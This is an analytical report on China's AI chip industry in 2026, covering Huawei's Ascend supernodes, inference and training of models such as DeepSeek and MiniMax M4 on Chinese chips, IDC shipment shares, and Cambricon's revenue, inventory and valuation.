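Huawei's next supernode, the Atlas 950, uses the 950DT chip. Huawei says a cabinet of 64 chips delivers 31.1 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic and draws about 100 kilowatts. That is 3.2 kilowatts per PFLOPS, four times as much as the GB200 rack and more than the CloudMatrix384. The 100 kilowatts may be a maximum that the cabinet rarely reaches. In 8-bit arithmetic, the 950DT uses 1.7 kilowatts per PFLOPS, but Nvidia's chips also speed up at lower precision, so Huawei's still use around four times as much power for the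 same computing speed.

Xu announced a supernode of 8,192 chips, but Huawei's product page lists configurations of 64 or 1,024. According to Epoch AI, the full size is difficult because Huawei can't give thousands of chips full-speed links to one another. Huawei instead connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight groups in the complete machine. Data travels between groups over shared connections that other traffic may be using. Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows a large job.

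Xu said that the full machine would have 56.8 times as many processors as the NVL144, a system Nvidia planned for late 2026, and 6.7 times the computing power. Each Nvidia processor would therefore be about 8.5 times as fast as a 950DT. Nvidia was counting each die as a processor at the time, and a Rubin chip has two dies, so a complete Rubin chip would be about 17 times as fast. Huawei's own figures agree with Epoch AI's estimate of the future gap.

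Huawei's plans for the Ascend 960 have also changed. In 2025 Xu announced a supernode of 15,488 chips, but Lockwood's notes on Huawei's September 2026 presentation describe the Atlas 960E, with up to 4,096 chips. It would match the 8-bit speed of the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 with half as many chips.

Other Chinese companies are building supernodes. T-Head has designed a switch that links 64 M890s at full speed, according to TMTPost's *Alibaba's T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 AI Chip for Agentic Workloads* (2026). CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases new AI chip, stepping up hardware race* (2026) describes Alibaba Cloud's Panjiu AL128, a supernode server that uses the M890.

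### Models that run on Chinese chips

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) is Huawei's most detailed account of inference on its own hardware. The researchers ran DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, and used separate groups of chips for prefill and decode. Each 910C processed 6,688 tokens a second in prefill and generated 1,943 a second in decode, with less than 50 milliseconds between each user's tokens. Under a 15-millisecond limit, decode fell to 538 tokens a second because each chip could serve fewer users at once.

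The paper reports that the 910C generated more tokens for each unit of arithmetic speed than Nvidia's H100 and H800 did in published results. This is good evidence that Huawei's software can use the chip well after Huawei's own engineers have spent months on one family of models, but weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer could achieve. Some customers can avoid porting altogether, because Huawei Cloud also sells access to models running on this machine, as *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes.

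Lockwood cites a less favorable figure, from a report that DeepSeek's research put the 910C at 60% of the H100's inference performance. On paper, the 910C has about 81% of the H100's 16-bit speed and 96% of its memory speed, so software or other inefficiencies would have kept it at least a quarter below its potential. The figure is more credible than most because DeepSeek buys chips rather than selling them, but it predates much of Huawei's software work.

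By 2026 DeepSeek was using Huawei's chips for its newest model, V4. Tom's Hardware reported that the company had trained the model on Nvidia chips but used Huawei's 950PR for inference.

#### MiniMax's M4

The Shanghai company MiniMax released M4 on 3 December 2026. The model has 2.74 trillion weights and uses 66 billion of them for each token, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). Even at 4 bits each, the weights take up about 1,370 gigabytes, so holding them takes at least 15 of the 96-gigabyte 950DTs.

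Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, reported MiniMax's claim that M4 runs at 1,589 tokens a second per chip on the 950DT, the same as rival models on Nvidia's GB300. 文少 (2026), in *MiniMax 发布旗舰模型 M4*, reported a stronger claim, that M4 on the 950DT had three times the throughput of Kimi-K3.1, another Chinese model, on the GB300. M4 can't both match a model's speed and triple it in the same test, so the two reports probably refer to different models or test settings.

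In either version, the test compares one model on a Huawei chip with another model on an Nvidia chip, so it does not show how the two chips would perform with the same model. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, attributes M4's speed to the design of the whole system. Chi and Xu report that only about 0.2% of the data enters the model's calculations, that M4 uses solid-state drives to supplement the chips' memory, and that its efficiency rose 55-fold in two months. Huawei did not improve the 950DT 55-fold in that time, so most of the gain came from the model and its software. Some of these methods would presumably also speed up M4 on a GB300.

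The result is still plausible. Each token takes about two operations for each of 66 billion weights, so at 1,589 tokens a second the 950DT does some 210 trillion operations a second, between a fifth and a quarter of its peak 8-bit speed. 文少 notes that the 950DT has 13% of the GB300's arithmetic speed and half its memory. A much weaker chip can compete in this work because most of the GB300's extra arithmetic speed would go unused.

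MiniMax reported these results at an output speed of 100 tokens a second per user, so each chip was serving about 16 users. A company that runs models for millions of people would also want to know how fast the chips are when conversations are long, requests are mixed and some chips fail. Nobody seems to have published an independent test that runs the same model on the 950DT and a recent Nvidia chip.

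Ascend 950 clusters have been in use for only a short time. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives 30 September as the start of the service in China. The first cluster in China built on the 950DT began work in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The cluster cost about $150 million, which would buy at most 7,500 chips at the price Epoch AI assumes.

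DeepSeek has much larger plans. Gerke, in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, reported that it intends to build a gigawatt-scale cluster of 950DTs. At the power Huawei gives for its cabinets, a gigawatt would run about 640,000 chips, twice the number of 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

Companies have trained large models on Ascends. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei trained a model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 of them. The researchers first used simulations to choose a model design that suited the hardware, then reduced the memory needed for training and the time the chips spent exchanging data. The training used 30% of the chips' theoretical speed. Training runs on Nvidia chips often reach 35% to 45%, though usually with simpler models that don't use experts. Huawei reports that the model performed about as well as DeepSeek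 R1.

The experiment shows that training on Ascends is possible, but at a scale well below that of the leading American companies. If the chips were 910Bs, with an estimated 16-bit speed of 376 trillion operations per second, the 6,000 chips together performed about 680 quadrillion useful operations per second. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, which would take these chips about 340 days, or about 160 days if they were 910Cs. Huawei also had advantages that its customers lack. It could design the model around the chip, and its own engineers knew the software.

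When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, according to Epoch AI, and DeepSeek returned to Nvidia. It also trained V4 on Nvidia chips. R2 was one project on an earlier generation of Ascends, so its failure doesn't prove that the 950DT would fail too. But DeepSeek is among China's most capable AI companies and had strong political reasons to succeed with a Chinese chip.

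Chi and Xu report that Chinese companies are training more models on Chinese chips, but M4 is weak evidence of this. 文少 says that the 950DT and the M890 run M4, but doesn't say they trained it. The article adds that M4's efficiency makes reinforcement learning cheaper. In this later stage of training, the model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Generating the answers is inference, so Chinese chips could do much of this stage even if companies keep using Nvidia's for the first stage. Yan gave M4 only 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power was the biggest constraint in building it.

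### Nvidia's lead and the chipmakers' claims

Li concludes that Nvidia "still rules frontier training" based on the chips' specifications and on which chips AI companies choose. The companies' choices are more convincing evidence, because DeepSeek had tried both Chinese and Nvidia chips. Beijing's willingness to allow some Nvidia H200s for training also supports Li's conclusion.

Chinese chipmakers describe their products more favourably. T-Head sells the M890 for both training and inference. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) says Huawei wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, and the head of its chip business, He Tingbo, told reporters that Huawei had found "pretty good solutions". These claims rest mostly on the companies' own specifications and tests, and on sales. Lockwood reports that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 CloudMatrix384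 supernodes by September 2026, up from 300 a year earlier.

Those sales prove that the chips are useful, because companies would not keep buying hardware that couldn't run their models. But buyers may still have preferred Nvidia's H200, which few of them could get at its normal price in 2026.

The chipmakers' claim is strongest for inference, which Huawei expects to become the largest source of demand for computing power. Most buyers run finished models and never train one at the scale of DeepSeek or OpenAI. The quality of Chinese chips is therefore unlikely to stop them from taking 90% of sales while foreign chips are scarce. If Beijing let companies import Nvidia's H200 freely, those that train large models would probably be the first to buy it, and those that only run them would have much less reason to switch back to Nvidia.

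## Which Chinese companies gain most

Press reports in August named Huawei and Cambricon as the biggest winners from Nvidia's retreat. Huawei is gaining more sales than any other company. Cambricon has grown faster, but T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, ships more chips than Cambricon. A group of smaller makers seems to have gained more market share than either Cambricon or T-Head.

### Where the claim comes from

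The Tom's Hardware article was about TrendForce's 90% forecast, but it attributed this claim to DIGITIMES. DIGITIMES's work supports the claim more strongly for Huawei than for Cambricon. In April, DIGITIMES forecast that Huawei would take more than half of China's high-end market because of its skill in building complete systems, with Cambricon among the competitors far behind. In July, Li named T-Head and Hygon alongside Huawei and Cambricon. *Huawei remains China's sole heavyweight in AI chips*, an earlier DIGITIMES article by Liu and Li, reported that speculation about Cambricon gaining ground had "quickly lost momentum".

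TrendForce named the same two companies in June, when it expected Chinese suppliers "led by Huawei and Cambricon" to gain market share, according to Deng. That group presumably leaves out T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin, because TrendForce counts in-house chips separately. Without those two, Cambricon was also second in IDC's count for 2025, with 116,000 chips to Huawei's 812,000. Hygon followed with 83,000, MetaX with 66,000 and Iluvatar CoreX with 49,000. TrendForce's pairing is therefore reasonable for companies that depend on selling chips to others, though it reflects their size more than their growth.

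Gao reported that Bloomberg Intelligence named a different pair, Huawei and Hygon, as likely to benefit. It based this on a survey of executives, mostly from outside the large internet companies, though many respondents were also considering Cambricon's chips.

### Who gained in IDC's count

For the first half of 2026, IDC gives Huawei's shipments as a number and the other companies' as rounded percentages, which TechNode lists. The table converts these percentages into numbers of chips and compares them with half of each company's 2025 total, because the coverage gives a first-half 2025 figure only for Huawei. The last row uses the 64% estimate of Chinese companies' combined share.

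| Company | Chips in 2025 | Chips in the first half of 2026 | Change from half of 2025 | Market share, 2025 to first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 | +41% | 20% to 28% |
| T-Head | 265,000 | about 141,000 | +6% | 7% to 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | about 100,000 | +73% | 3% to 5% |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | about 80,000 | +38% | 3% to 4% |
| Hygon | 83,000 | about 60,000 | +45% | 2% to 3% |
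| Other Chinese makers | about 250,000 | about 340,000 | about +170% | 6% to 17% |

Huawei added the most chips of any company. Cambricon probably grew fastest of the five named companies, but its 5% share is rounded and could mean 90,000 to 110,000 chips, or growth of 56% to 90%. Hygon could have grown by as much as 69%.

Surprisingly, the smaller makers in the last row gained the most market share, about 11 percentage points, compared with 8 for Huawei and 2 for Cambricon. Their figure is less certain because it is calculated by subtraction and depends on the 64% estimate. But even if AMD had kept its 4% share from 2025, the smaller makers would still have about 15%. Many of their chips may be cheap cards that TrendForce doesn't count as high-end. If so, TrendForce could be right that two companies lead the high-end market.

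Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more than they had a year earlier. Huawei gained on Nvidia, but its share of Chinese suppliers' shipments fell from 49% in 2025 to 44% in the first half of 2026 because its Chinese competitors grew faster.

#### Revenue and outside customers

T-Head shipped about 40% more chips than Cambricon in the first half but probably earned less from them. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in March that T-Head's annualised revenue was on the order of 10 billion yuan, according to 虎嗅网. That would be roughly 5 billion yuan for a half, compared with Cambricon's 6 billion. Wu's figure is approximate, and T-Head may not charge other parts of Alibaba market prices.

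The average Cambricon chip brought in about 60,000 yuan ($9,000), if nearly all the company's revenue came from accelerators. Huawei's average for 2025 was about $9,200, and T-Head's would be about $5,300.

The ranking could also change if analysts counted only sales to outside customers. Cambricon has no large cloud business of its own, so nearly all its chips go to other companies. If Alibaba kept more than about 30% of T-Head's chips, T-Head would have sold fewer to outside customers than Cambricon. Huawei also runs a cloud service on its own chips, so its lead would shrink, but it is so far ahead that it would almost certainly stay first.

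### Huawei

Huawei expects revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huawei bases this forecast on orders it has already received from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. These orders make the forecast better evidence than a general estimate of demand, though Huawei still has to make the chips.

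Much of the demand followed DeepSeek's release of its V4 model in April. DeepSeek gave Huawei's engineers early access so that they could prepare the model for Ascend chips, but gave none to Nvidia or AMD. Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud offered V4 within hours of its release. Chinese cloud companies brought forward their purchases, and the price of the Ascend 950PR reportedly rose by about 20%.

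V4 could raise chip prices in 2026 much more easily than chip output. JPMorgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to packaging, compared with about three months for a similar process at TSMC. A wafer that SMIC started when V4 came out would yield finished chips only around December.

Huawei's revenue forecast of $12 billion is consistent with its production plans. The company aims to make about 750,000 950PRs in 2026 and ship most of them in the second half. Together with the 572,000 chips from the first half, that makes about 1.32 million for the year. The average revenue per chip would be about $9,100, close to the 2025 average. This assumes that few of the first-half chips were 950PRs and that Huawei sells little else in the second half. Xu Zhijun said Huawei would supply as many chips as it could produce.

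Several forecasts give Huawei half of the market or more. Bernstein forecast about 50% for 2026, DIGITIMES forecasts more than 50%, and Mujtaba's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* reported 60%. IDC's 28% is lower mostly because IDC defines the market more broadly. If DIGITIMES's 2.123 million Chinese high-end chips made up 90% of the market, the whole market would be about 2.36 million chips, and Huawei's 1.32 million would be 56% of it. Under IDC's definition, and with the 19% market growth that IDC projects, the same 1.32 million chips would be 28% of the market.

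Huawei's forecast also casts doubt on one of Bernstein's. Bernstein expected the value of all Chinese supply to grow by only $3 billion in 2026. Huawei expects an increase of $4.5 billion from its own sales, and Cambricon had already added about $700 million in nine months. Unless other Chinese makers lose a lot of revenue, Bernstein's forecast is too low or covers fewer products.

### Cambricon

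Cambricon was a small company losing money two years before its record results in 2026. Yeo and Li (2025) reported in *China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek* that its revenue rose about 44-fold in the first half of 2025, after the Chinese government encouraged companies to use domestic chips. Revenue then roughly doubled again.

| Period | Revenue (billions of yuan) | Net profit (billions of yuan) |
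|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | about 0.07 | −0.53 |
| First half of 2025 | 2.9 | 1.03 |
| First half of 2026 | 6.0 | 2.31 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.53 | 1.40 |

Cambricon's gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was near 55% in the first half of 2026, according to Li's *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges* (2026). The third quarter was its best since it listed its shares. Government subsidies were only about 3% of the profit for the first nine months, based on figures in *2026年第三季度报告* (2026) by 寒武纪, Cambricon's Chinese name. The lack of foreign competition is more valuable help from the government, but it doesn't appear in the accounts as a subsidy.

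Cambricon remains small next to its competitors. Its revenue for 2026 would be about 13 billion yuan, or $2 billion, if the fourth quarter matched the third. That is a sixth of the revenue Huawei expects. Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter of 2025 was $46.7 billion (Fortune, 2025), nearly 90 times Cambricon's in its record quarter.

#### Customers

Cambricon probably depends on a few large buyers. TrendForce identifies China's largest internet companies as the main source of demand for Huawei's and Cambricon's chips. One order for 10,000 chips at 60,000 yuan each would be worth 600 million yuan, about 17% of Cambricon's third-quarter revenue. Several of these buyers also design their own chips or order from Huawei, so Cambricon could lose a large part of its sales if one or two of them changed their plans.

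#### Inventory

Cambricon's profits have so far produced little cash. In the third quarter, its operations used 84 million yuan more cash than they brought in, and its cash fell to 555 million yuan, less than half the June amount, according to 郑 (2026), in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*. Much of the money went into inventory, which rose from 4.9 billion yuan at the start of the year to 11.7 billion at the end of September. Over the same period, advance payments to suppliers quadrupled to 3 billion yuan. Both 郑 and 李 (2026), in *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%*, interpret the figures as a sign that Cambricon is stocking up.

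Cambricon's inventory is very large compared with its sales. Companies record inventory at cost, and Cambricon's costs are about 45% of its prices, so 11.7 billion yuan of inventory could become about 26 billion yuan of revenue, more than seven quarters of sales at the latest pace. Some of the inventory must be chips still in production. If Cambricon takes eight months to make its chips, as Huawei does, unfinished chips would account for at most about 4 billion yuan of the inventory at the current rate of sales.

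The rest could be memory and wafers that Cambricon bought while they were available, which would be an advantage in a shortage, but it could also include chips that are hard to sell. Customers had paid only 141 million yuan in advance, so Cambricon bears nearly all the risk that it has bought the wrong parts or too many of them.

#### The share price

Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026) gives a share price of 968 yuan on 26 October. Cambricon had about 628 million shares, so it was worth around 608 billion yuan, or $91 billion. If its fourth-quarter earnings matched the third quarter's, it would earn about 8.14 yuan a share in 2026. The shares therefore cost about 119 times those earnings, even after falling 37% between late June and 23 October.

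That price makes sense only if profits grow several times over. Cambricon aims for at least 100 billion yuan of revenue in total from 2026 to 2028. To reach that from 13 billion in 2026, revenue would have to more than double in each of the next two years, to about 28 billion in 2027 and 59 billion in 2028. If Cambricon managed that and kept its profit margin of 39%, the October price would be about 26 times its 2028 earnings.

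The existing inventory could supply most of the sales the target requires for 2027, but Cambricon's revenue has recently grown too slowly to meet the target. It rose 7.8% from the first quarter to the second and 13.5% from the second to the third. Growth of 13.5% every quarter would compound to 66% a year, and the target requires about 113%. Reaching 59 billion yuan in revenue in 2028 would also require selling nearly a million chips at 60,000 yuan each, about five times the current annual rate.

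Investors who expect Cambricon to gain a lot may still lose money, because its share price already reflects much of the expected growth. The company's market value was $80 billion in August 2025 and had risen by only about 14% by October 2026, while its revenue had doubled.

### Why cloud companies design their own chips

Huawei supplies chips to other cloud companies and competes with them. Semiconductor Engineering cites shares of China's cloud market of 33% for Alibaba, 18% for Huawei and 10% for Tencent. When Alibaba buys Ascend chips, it pays a rival and lets that rival see how much computing power it is adding. In a shortage, Huawei also has to choose between its customers' orders and the needs of its own cloud. There is no public evidence that Huawei has favoured itself, but Alibaba has good reason not to rely on Huawei.

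Cambricon doesn't compete with cloud companies, but its chips carry a 55% gross margin, which leaves about 33,000 yuan of a 60,000-yuan chip after direct costs. It is on course to spend about 1.75 billion yuan on research and development in 2026. A cloud company that could design an equally good chip for the same money would recover that spending at about 53,000 chips a year. In 2025, Kunlunxin shipped more than twice that number and T-Head five times.

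A company can also design its chip around the models it runs most. 虎嗅网 reports that such chips can do 1.5 to 3 times as much work as a general-purpose GPU for the same electricity and cut computing costs by more than 35%. Those gains depend on the work staying much the same, so a new kind of model could reduce them.

Alibaba and Baidu compete with Cambricon by using their own chips in place of ones they would otherwise have bought, and increasingly by selling their chips to others. Baidu first tested Kunlunxin's P800 on its own services, then won 70% to 100% of several lots in a tender by the state-owned telecoms operator China Mobile. Baidu wants to list Kunlunxin separately at a valuation of about $50 billion, and Alibaba has not ruled out a separate listing for T-Head. Listing separately could help Kunlunxin win customers who don't want to buy from Baidu.

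Alibaba and Tencent still ordered Huawei's 950PR, so their own chips don't meet all their needs. T-Head's slow growth in the first half suggests that designing a chip doesn't guarantee an adequate supply of it. Alibaba plans to start mass-producing its next chip, the Zhenwu V900, in early 2027 and expects annual shipments to rise sharply.

### The newly listed designers

MetaX, one of the recently listed GPU designers, is growing faster than Cambricon. It expected revenue of 2.5 to 3.1 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, up 106% to 151% from a year earlier. For the third quarter alone, 郑 calculates growth of 279% to 455%.

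MetaX's profits are less convincing. It forecast a profit of 587 to 717 million yuan for the first nine months, but almost all of that came in the first half. The third-quarter result could be anywhere from a loss of 25 million yuan to a profit of 105 million, even though quarterly revenue had probably risen sharply. Either costs rose quickly or the first half included gains that did not recur.

Moore Threads and Biren, two other GPU designers, are less well documented. Enki AI's *China’s Top 10 AI Chip Companies Leading the Self-Sufficiency Surge in 2025*, a weaker source, reports that Moore Threads expected its revenue to triple in 2025 and that Biren raised $207 million that year before listing in January 2026. Both are probably among the smaller makers that gained so much in IDC's count, but the published figures don't show how much of the gain was theirs. Hygon is more established and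 growing more slowly. The financial site that published 李 put Hygon's third-quarter revenue growth at 45%, a figure that includes sales of general-purpose server processors.

Software may protect the leading chipmakers less than it used to. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, most Chinese chipmakers needed more than ten days to get it running on their chips, according to CNFOL. In October 2026, several of them had the model Step 5 Preview running the day it came out. It may not run fast on all of their chips, but customers now have more suppliers to choose from.

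### Who gets the foundry capacity

Demand exceeds supply, so a designer's sales depend largely on how many wafers it can get. According to 虎嗅网, Huawei has reserved about 43% of SMIC's N+2 capacity through long-term contracts. If the process produces the estimated 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, Huawei would get about 1.1 million, leaving about 1.5 million for everyone else.

Huawei's competitors already seem to be using all of their capacity. They shipped about 720,000 chips in the first half, an annual rate of 1.44 million. Huawei has 43% of the capacity and 44% of Chinese shipments. The match may be partly coincidence, because some chips contain foreign dies from old stock and SMIC makes the 950PR on its newer N+3 process. But it is consistent with capacity limiting how much each company can sell.

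Each company has a different way to secure wafers. Huawei has long-term contracts, and two dedicated plants are on the way. Cambricon can pay in advance, and its prepayments of 3 billion yuan equal almost two quarters of its production costs. Alibaba and Baidu can fund their chip units from their other businesses. MetaX, which may barely have broken even in the third quarter, would find it harder to outbid them. But a small designer with official backing could still do well, because the government helps allocate capacity.

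If capacity outside Huawei's contracts stayed the same, one company could grow only by taking wafers from another. Cambricon's target implies about 460,000 chips in 2027 at current prices, roughly 260,000 more than its present annual rate. That increase is nearly as large as T-Head's entire output, and T-Head plans to expand in the same year. Cambricon would need fewer new chips if it drew on its inventory or raised prices. Otherwise, both companies can meet their plans only if SMIC expands quickly or smaller designers get fewer wafers.
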